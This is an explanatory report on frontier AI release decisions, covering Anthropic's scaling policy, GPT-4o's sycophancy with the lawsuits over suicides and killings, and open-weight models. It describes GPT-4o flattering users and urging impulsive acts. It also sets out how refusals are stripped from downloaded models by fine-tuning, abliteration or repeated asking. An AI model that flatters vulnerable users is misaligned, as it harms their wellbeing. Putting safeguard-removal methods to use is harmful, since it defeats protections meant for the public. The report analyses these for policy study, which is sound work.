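These are reasons to build frontier models, but Anthropic could in principle have built them without selling anything. A commenter on a forum copy of the essay *Anthropic Core Views on AI Safety* asked what deploying Claude was for, and said that if the aim was to fund safety research, Anthropic should say so.

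A year later, Amodei told TIME that Claude 3, Anthropic's model of early 2024, cost between $30 million and $300 million to train. He expected frontier models to cost about $1 billion each in 2024, and on that trend the next generation would cost about $10 billion. No research charity has that much money, so Anthropic needed investors, who want the companies they fund to have customers.

Anthropic also hoped that if it succeeded as a company, it could influence its rivals. Amodei called this a "race to the top", in which companies copy good safety practices because customers, staff and governments come to expect them. This has partly happened. Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, which helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union.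 Anthropic may not have needed to sell a frontier model to achieve this, although companies and lawmakers would probably have paid less attention to a small institute.

### Race, money and rivals

Many critics object that releasing models speeds up the race. Amodei says he feared this before anyone had released anything, and that it then happened within months. How much ChatGPT sped it up is harder to measure. Amodei said that a couple of other companies could already see how powerful such models were, so one of them would probably have released something before long. Had Anthropic gone first, the rush might have started about three months earlier, which fits his claim that waiting gained a few months. Any harm from the race would come from companies cutting testing short to keep up, which outsiders rarely see.

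The critics also fault Anthropic. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate* points out that Amodei co-led the OpenAI team behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, and that several other researchers who scaled up those models were also among Anthropic's founders or early leaders. Claude 3 was by some measures the most capable public model when it came out in March 2024, so by then Anthropic was helping to set the pace. Its defenders can reply that one more competitor adds little to a race already under way, which is plausible if the company stays slightly behind but less so if it leads.

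Others suspect commercial motives. The independent researcher Andy Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, a note on *Core views*, complained that Anthropic did not discuss the incentives of its founders, funders and staff, all of whom would face strong pressure to accelerate. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* remarks that OpenAI's newer outlook "aligns well with their commercial strategy". That doesn't make the outlook wrong. But because OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to release ChatGPT, the release doesn't show which mattered more to the company.

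Decisions where the two conflict are better evidence, and Anthropic's decision in 2022 is the best early example. Perrigo estimates that it probably cost the company billions of dollars. But Amodei could not have known that at the time, since even OpenAI's employees did not foresee how popular a chatbot would be. He gave up an uncertain chance of a fortune, so his decision is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do if it knew a fortune was at stake.

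A further objection to the claim that others will do it anyway is that these "others" were often former colleagues making the same argument. Anthropic later described itself as making a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have careful developers at the front (quoted by kouteiheika, a commenter on Hacker News). Altman had said much the same about Google in 2015. *The Race to Dominate A.I* (Barrington Hills Observer, 2023) traces how people who each believed that they alone could be trusted with AI kept splitting off to found new laboratories, and how every split increased the competition.

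Amodei compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two laboratories each choose to wait or to release, and rate the results from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). If both wait, each gets 3. If only one releases, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both release, each gets 2. Whatever the other does, a laboratory gains a point by releasing, so both release and get 2 instead of 3. Each correctly expects the other to release, but only because both reason this way.

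Amodei proposes changing the payoffs through regulation and through customers who prefer safer products. Laboratories could also make conditional promises. If each commits to waiting as long as the other waits, and each can check that the other is doing so, neither gains by releasing first. Anthropic's current policy contains promises roughly like this.

### What Anthropic now promises

Anthropic used to promise more than it does now. The executive summary of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks acceptable. That commitment did not depend on what competitors did.

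Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. In the current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first group includes keeping up its existing protections against biological and chemical weapons. Of the more ambitious second group it writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, it argues, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, put it more bluntly to TIME, in a remark repeated in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*: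 unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". (OpenAI had given itself some room to respond to rivals' releases in 2025.)

In an appendix, Anthropic makes three promises that depend on its competitors.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads, and no competitor will soon catch up | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
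| All competitors at the same level can show strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay as needed to do so |
| One competitor adopts a clearly better measure at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first two promises cover only "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress. None of the three requires a delay when the race is close and at least one rival is careless, which is when Anthropic would lose the most by waiting. The second promise also requires strong evidence about competitors' safety measures, and companies keep much of that evidence secret.

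People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* summarises the change as the end of a commitment not to release potentially unsafe models "if someone else did it first", and reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely see a broken promise. A supporter who had pushed for the change replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The supporter accepted that people had easily come away thinking Anthropic had bound itself to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a reader quoted an older description of such policies, which said developers would delay "if needed" until protections were ready, and thought it would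 be strange if that had silently meant "unless other groups are not also delaying". Anthropic did give a warning, but the critics have a point, because a promise of restraint matters most when rivals show none, and Anthropic has now excluded that case.

In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause even when the policy does not require it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that November that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay announcing the pause, said that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or forced by rules, to withhold it at signs of trouble. The company's shares jumped on the news, according to *Anthropic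 hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Investors apparently did not expect the pause to cost Anthropic much, so the pause is weaker evidence of a willingness to sacrifice profit than the 2022 decision.

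## GPT-4o, 2024–2026: harm to the people using it

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's standard model until August 2025. GPT-4o is best known for the harm it allegedly did to its own users, whereas the misuses OpenAI had listed for GPT-2 all involved people using a model against someone else. Families have sued OpenAI over suicides that followed long conversations with ChatGPT. Victims and governments have also taken legal action over killings by people who had used the chatbot.

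### How a chatbot can harm its user

Developers shape a chatbot's manner partly by scoring its answers to many prompts and training it to give more of the kinds of answer that score well. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Rewarding users' approval is risky because people tend to like being agreed with.

The weight given to approval can determine which answer scores higher. In a made-up example, an honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66, if approval makes up a fifth of the total, but the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65, if approval makes up half.

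Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than other people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who got sycophantic advice about a personal conflict became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace. They still rated the sycophantic answers as better, so a company can't count on its users to complain about this fault.

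Long conversations increase the risk of harm. A model writes each reply as a continuation of the conversation, so hundreds of despairing or deluded messages probably make a similar reply more likely. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations. A chatbot that is warm, remembers past chats and is always available also encourages people to rely on it instead of friends. Lonely or distressed people are likely to have some of the longest conversations, so the safeguards may be least reliable for the users who most need them.

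### The update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By 27 April the company could see a problem and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

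OpenAI's own review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that several changes that had each looked beneficial had together weakened the main training signal that kept sycophancy in check. The automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, though its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. It sided with the trial users over the expert testers, which it later called "the wrong call".

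The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered malicious use, although OpenAI also checked answers to questions about suicide and health. Testing whether a model will help an attacker does not show whether it agrees too readily with a troubled person who has asked for nothing forbidden. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let personality problems block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions.

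Many users did not want to lose GPT-4o. OpenAI removed it in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, then restored it for paying subscribers after they protested. Some had grown attached to its people-pleasing style, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). In January 2026 the company announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT for good on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) cited improvements in newer models and low use, and did not mention the lawsuits. Only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, though that would be 800,000 people if ChatGPT had 800 million users. Some users tried to build their own versions, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (2026). The protests are hard to interpret, because people would fight to keep a model that helped them, but also one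 they depended on too heavily.

### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates the percentages of users who show signs of serious distress. The Australian Psychological Society converted two of these percentages into numbers of people, using OpenAI's figure of more than 800 million weekly users. This report converts the third in the same way.

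| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. OpenAI also warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, and that its system can't catch a useful share of them without some false alarms.

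These figures show how many people in distress talk to ChatGPT, but not how many it made worse or better. About 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year worldwide, according to the World Health Organization. At that rate, about 72,000 ChatGPT users would die by suicide each year, or nearly 1,400 a week, even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Some deaths soon after a conversation with ChatGPT are therefore to be expected. But a real effect could also easily go unnoticed. If ChatGPT raised the rate by one percent, about 720 more people would die each year, and national statistics would be very unlikely to show the increase.

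### Clinical and experimental studies

Fang and colleagues (2025), a team from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks, by text or by voice, for personal or impersonal conversations. Participants who spent more time with it tended to end up lonelier and more dependent on it. However, they chose how much time to spend, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse. The study also had no group that went without a chatbot, so the researchers could not compare users with similar people who didn't use one.

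The best evidence of benefit comes from Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built for therapy. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) describes how they gave it to about half of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and put the rest on a waiting list. After four weeks, the Therabot group's symptoms had improved considerably more. The result suggests that confiding in a chatbot need not be harmful, but it is weak evidence about GPT-4o, because clinical experts helped write Therabot's training conversations and staff monitored its messages.

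Olsen and colleagues (2026) searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark for mentions of chatbots. A chatbot seemed to have strengthened some patients' delusions, while other patients had used one constructively, for example to understand their symptoms. Clinical records can't establish cause, and they miss patients whose doctors never asked about chatbots. Together, these studies make it plausible that a sycophantic model harms some vulnerable people, but they don't establish how many.

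### The lawsuits over suicides

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They claimed wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They said ChatGPT had encouraged him and drawn him away from his family. They also argued that OpenAI could have cut off conversations about self-harm, since it already blocked requests for copyrighted material. OpenAI replied in court that it had not caused his death, that he had broken its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

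Adam Raine died two weeks before the April update, so the sycophantic version that OpenAI withdrew could not have contributed to his death. His parents' complaint is about the usual version of GPT-4o.

Seven more suits followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative (Fortune, 2025). In June 2026, a Canadian mother sued OpenAI over her daughter's death (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). In another case, the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, told KQED that ChatGPT had made his son believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*).

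The courts have so far dealt mainly with procedure. In February 2026, a California court consolidated twelve of the cases (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). In August, the judge appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). At the start of December, the families were still waiting for a ruling on whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

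Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October 2026, four months after Florida did (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They accuse the company of calling its products safe when they were harmful, and describe sycophancy and imitated emotion as ways of keeping people hooked. Their suits resemble earlier ones against Meta over social media.

The families' evidence includes the conversations themselves, which population statistics lack. The conversations can show that a model encouraged someone, but not what that person would have done without it.

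### Users who killed others

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate says ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a parallel suit over the two deaths, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The decision did not settle whether the suit's claims are true.

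A shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 killed two people and wounded six. Florida opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI after prosecutors reviewed the accused gunman's chats with ChatGPT. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the chatbot had given factual answers available from public sources and had not encouraged any crime (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI*). Prosecutors have entered more than 200 AI messages into evidence against the accused, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). In response to a woman's lawsuit over the shooting, OpenAI argued that it could not have known the accused gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

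OpenAI argues in Florida that ChatGPT gave the gunman no uplift, because he could have found the same facts elsewhere. That argument would not answer the claim in the Soelberg case that ChatGPT helped to create the intention to do harm.

OpenAI had the clearest warning before the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people there, injured about 25 and then took her own life, according to police statements in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote that an automated system had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025. Staff reviewed the account and banned it, but did not tell the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". She opened a second account, which OpenAI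 found only after her name became public.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the account under its current rules. The company no longer expects a user to have mentioned a target, a means and a time before it reports an account. It had begun revising these rules several months before her letter, so it apparently did not review the accounts it had already banned. DW reported that Altman apologised for not alerting the police.

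British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026, alleging that the company's reviewers recommended telling the police and its leaders refused. No court has yet tested this allegation. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company declined to give the province the shooter's conversations and wants the victims' suits heard in Canada instead of California. *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that thirty witnesses had filed new suits that month, and that the province's premier blamed the suits on OpenAI for walking away from mediation.

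Without seeing the conversations, outsiders can't judge whether ChatGPT encouraged the attacker or whether a call to the police would have stopped her. The case shows the value and the limits of keeping a model on the developer's own computers. If she had used a downloaded model, nobody would have noticed. But OpenAI could ban only an account, not the person behind it, and the monitoring achieved little because nobody passed the warning on.

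### Foresight and repair

Researchers knew that language models could be sycophantic before GPT-4o came out. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. OpenAI warned of emotional reliance in its GPT-4o safety report in August 2024, three months after the release but well before most of the known deaths. It also had staff studying the problem, but did not make their work part of its launch checks. There is less sign that anyone publicly predicted deaths and litigation on this scale.

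Advocates of iterative deployment expect release to expose such faults and developers to then fix them. The April update fits this well, since OpenAI noticed the problem within days and withdrew the update. But that version was bad enough for many people to notice at once. The milder sycophancy of the ordinary GPT-4o lasted much longer, and its effects were hidden in private conversations.

OpenAI announced most of its fixes after the Raines sued. In September 2025 it said it was starting to send some sensitive conversations to models that reason before answering, and planned stronger protections for teenagers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). In October it reported that clinicians judged an updated GPT-5 to give 52 percent fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about suicide. The clinicians agreed with one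 another only 71 to 77 percent of the time, and OpenAI had written the definition of a good answer with expert advice. Still, a difference that large probably reflects a real improvement.

Public use helped with these repairs, because OpenAI based some of its new tests on real situations. But more than 170 clinicians also helped by writing model answers and rating responses, and OpenAI could have asked them to do much of that before May 2024. Public use alone also didn't teach the company enough. The previous GPT-5, released after more than a year of public experience with GPT-4o, behaved as OpenAI wanted 27 percent of the time on the company's new test of difficult mental-health conversations, compared with 92 percent for the October version.

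## Llama, DeepSeek and gpt-oss: models anyone can download

OpenAI could withdraw the faulty GPT-4o update within days because the model ran only on computers the company controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights can never withdraw them. Meta, DeepSeek, OpenAI and others have nonetheless published models close to the best of their time. In December 2026 the strongest model that anyone could download was about three months behind the strongest one sold commercially.

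### What a developer gives up

Besides the monitoring, blocking and recall described in the first section, a developer that publishes weights loses the chance to repair weak safeguards later, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out. (AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.)

Downloaded models keep their trained refusals, but users can remove them. One way is to train the model further, rewarding it for complying with requests it used to refuse. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss and reduced refusals to almost zero without making the model less capable. Another method, called abliteration, finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and suppresses it. Attackers often need neither method, and AISI got past the occasional refusals of DeepSeek's V4-Pro by asking again. A US government test, CAISI's *Assessment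 of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), found that this Chinese model refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an attack on a browser component.

The largest open models are too big for a home computer. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.5 terabytes even when stored at half a byte each, so most users have to rent specialised chips. The companies that rent out these chips could in principle watch for misuse, but they have no duty to the model's developer, and a government or a well-funded gang can buy its own chips.

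### Meta: from leak to policy, and partly back

In February 2023, Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and Meta could not get them back.

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 openly, including for commercial use. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in a post that a more open ecosystem "would unlock more progress" (Fortune, 2024). By July 2024 the largest Llama 3 model matched or beat the best closed models on several tests.

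Zuckerberg set out his full case that month in an essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He wrote that Apple's control of the iPhone had limited what Meta could build, and he did not want Meta to depend similarly on a rival for AI. Giving Llama away cost the company little, he said, because "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". He also argued that open models would be safer because many people could scrutinise them, and would stop a few companies from holding all the power. He thought the risk of misuse should be judged against what people could already find through a search engine, and he expected large institutions with more computing power to keep small bad actors in check.

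The argument that release allows outside scrutiny works less well for models than for ordinary open-source software. Programmers can read and fix source code, and users then install the repaired version, but nobody can read billions of weights that way, and an attacker can keep the old copy. Outsiders also rarely get everything they would need. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined came with the full account of training data that the usual definition of open source requires. Still, some safety research, including some of AISI's own, is impossible without the weights.

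The argument from power is stronger. People who hold the weights can keep their data private, adapt the model to their needs and continue using it after the developer stops offering it. GPT-4o's admirers could not keep using it in this way. Mozilla describes a Māori broadcaster that builds speech models for a language with no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone without a signal. These are good reasons to have open models, but they are weaker support for opening the most capable ones, since a model that diagnoses crop disease on a phone has little potential for criminal use.

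Zuckerberg himself later drew a similar distinction, writing in July 2025 that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta published no weights when it launched Muse Spark in April 2026. That August, Zuckerberg argued for openness again in a manifesto, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). In October Meta published Muse Spark Open, saying that the model had received extra safety training and met the company's internal risk thresholds (Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*). It kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed, and its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, cited security and performance (Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Most of Zuckerberg's original reasons for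 openness still apply to releasing Meta's second-best model.

### DeepSeek, OpenAI and the Chinese models of 2026

DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that grew out of a hedge fund, released R1 in January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone use, alter or sell it. R1 reasons through a problem in writing before it answers. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that R1 matched a closed model released 130 days earlier. In summer 2024, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave the Chinese outlet 36Kr his reasons for openness, none of which concerned misuse. He thought that secrecy gave a company only a temporary lead, that DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its staff, and that publishing earned respect and helped to attract talent.

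R1 also affected OpenAI. In late January 2025, Altman told users in an online Q&A that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" over open source. That August, the company released gpt-oss in two sizes, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. OpenAI said it wanted to let people run and adapt a capable model on their own machines, to lower costs for small organisations and poorer countries, and to have the world build on American models and democratic values.

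That last aim depended on people choosing American models over Chinese ones, and for the following year the Chinese models were better. Lambert (2026) counted more than 20 Chinese open models ahead of the best Western one, excluding Muse Spark Open and another American model from the same week, in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*. The leaders in 2026 were Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

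Moonshot took more care with K3.1 Pro. In *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the company says it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to avoid pushing the limits of what free models can do. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released version solved 81 percent. DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent, so by this measure Moonshot gave attackers nothing new. But the released version still solved far more than Kimi K3, announced three months earlier, which solved 33.3 percent. Attackers might also be able to train the missing knowledge back in.

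### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as possible. Developers of open models had usually tested how often the version they were about to publish refused harmful requests, which means little if anyone can remove the refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead took the role of an attacker with machine-learning expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

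OpenAI researchers first trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing harmful requests. For biology, they then gave it a web browser and trained it on questions about unwritten laboratory know-how and on experimental protocols into which another model had inserted errors. For hacking, they trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions, in which players break into a program to find hidden text.

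The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below "High", the level in its Preparedness Framework at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The biology tests also included the Chinese open models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Area | The altered gpt-oss against o3 | Against the Chinese open models |
|---|---|---|
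| Biology, OpenAI's tests | One point better on one test, worse on the others | Generally the best, often by little |
| Biology, tests by the non-profit SecureBio | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, the only one tested |
| Hacking | No better on any test, and usually worse | Not compared |

Training gpt-oss for hacking barely helped. It usually failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon. Every model, including o3, failed all the exercises in simulated computer networks unless it received hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts while searching public code at home, but not while trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

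OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either area, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI released the model partly because of this conclusion.

The conclusion is sounder for hacking than for biology. In biology the altered model roughly equalled o3 on the outside tests, so the conclusion depends heavily on whether OpenAI was right to place o3 below its High threshold, and only a month earlier the company had begun treating ChatGPT Agent as High. Wallace and colleagues also admit that their training data was fairly small and their software tools simple, so a determined attacker might get more out of the model. They gave the Chinese models no such training, so gpt-oss's lead over them is probably smaller than it looks, which counts in gpt-oss's favour. But the test covers only what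 attackers could do in 2025, and the weights will still be available when people have better training methods.

### The marginal-risk test

OpenAI's comparison with other open models is an example of marginal-risk reasoning. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a six-step framework for judging an open model by the risk it adds beyond what closed models or older technology already make possible. This is the idea of uplift applied to release decisions. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises the steps.

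In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, had GLM-5.3 study security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet sent to users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the model turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Each attack needed one click from the victim.

1. *Specify the threat.* A criminal with modest skills uses a downloaded model to work backwards from a published fix to the flaw, then attacks people whose browsers have not yet updated.
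2. *Establish the existing risk.* Skilled attackers have long done this by hand, but few people have the skill.
3. *Look at existing defences.* Browsers update themselves, so each attack works for a limited time, and the victim still has to click.
4. *Find evidence of added risk.* A thousand dollars is cheap for a working browser attack. Closed models might do it too, but their developers can block the request or ban the account. If GLM-5.3 did not exist, though, a criminal could try another open model of similar ability.
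5. *Ask how hard the new risk is to defend against.* Browser makers could ship fixes sooner after publishing them, or publish them later. Either would be much easier than preparing for a new pathogen.
6. *State the uncertainty.* Experts ran this test. It does not show that criminals have done the same, or how many people they could reach.

Open models as a group seem to add a real risk here, at least until browser makers change their habits, though GLM-5.3 alone may add very little. A developer deciding whether to publish one model will naturally consider only the risk added by that model, which raises the problem of the shifting baseline described in the first section. Wallace and colleagues saw this problem and urged developers to consider absolute risk as well. They expected that even small open models might eventually reach OpenAI's High level.

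In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to say how much open models added to the risk of cyberattacks or bioweapons. This lack of evidence does not mean the risk is low.

### Known misuse

The clearest documented harm involves image generators, which are not frontier models in the sense used here. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks down images of child sexual abuse, reported that offenders were producing such images with freely downloaded software on their own computers, where nobody could detect them. Open weights mattered because a company running an image service could have blocked the requests.

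For language models, the record of harm is thinner and the cases are more unusual. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an early Llama model into a tool for military intelligence. Meta's terms forbade this, but Meta had no means of enforcing them, and the case came to light only because the researchers published papers about it. In August 2025, three weeks after gpt-oss came out, the security company ESET reported finding ransomware (software that locks a victim's files for money) that used the smaller gpt-oss model to write its code. The ransomware turned out to be a prototype by academics at New York University, and no one had used it in an attack.

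In both cases the model was identifiable because the researchers had named it or its name was in the program. Investigators usually have neither clue, and criminals can rename a model before selling access to it. Closed models are probably overrepresented among the known cases, since they are the only ones that leave logs their developers can search.

Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety non-profit SaferAI told reporters that this was overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can (The Next Web). His objection seems right for hospitals but weaker for browser makers and large technology companies, which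 can fix their products for all users at once.

### How long a delay lasts

Several groups have measured how far open models trail closed ones, usually as the time since a closed model first achieved the same score. Epoch AI combines many tests of general ability into one index, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* does the same for hacking.

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
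|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General ability, Amazon's Ergo (the best American open model) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete | About 4.4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
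| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The gap grows by a day each day until the next open release. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind a month later. Well-known tests may also overstate open models' abilities. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.2 scored between two recent Claude models on standard coding tests, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than an older Claude model on a software test that no developer had seen.

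A company that withholds a model with dangerous hacking abilities can expect people to have a similar one, without safeguards, in roughly half a year. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the delay may be shrinking. The downloadable model may also be far cheaper to run. A long simulated attack that cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 would cost an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far.

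These figures measure the time between public releases, and open developers might take more or less time to match a model that is withheld. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and withholds it until April, and open developers are normally five months behind. They will match it around June if they make progress independently, whatever the company does. But if they rely on training their models on the closed model's answers, the five months start in April and they will match it around September. The gap may also widen after a sudden jump in ability. AISI warned that its results did not predict how soon open models would match the large advances in hacking made by two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026. In CAISI's test of building browser attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent and Mythos Preview scored 57 percent.

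Six months is long enough to fix a good deal of software if its maintainers can use the withheld model during that time, but much too short to develop and stockpile vaccines.

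## Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent, 2025: released with biological-weapons safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and run code to carry out tasks. Each company thought its model might be able to help someone without expert training make a biological weapon. Neither had proof, and both released their models to the public with extra safeguards.

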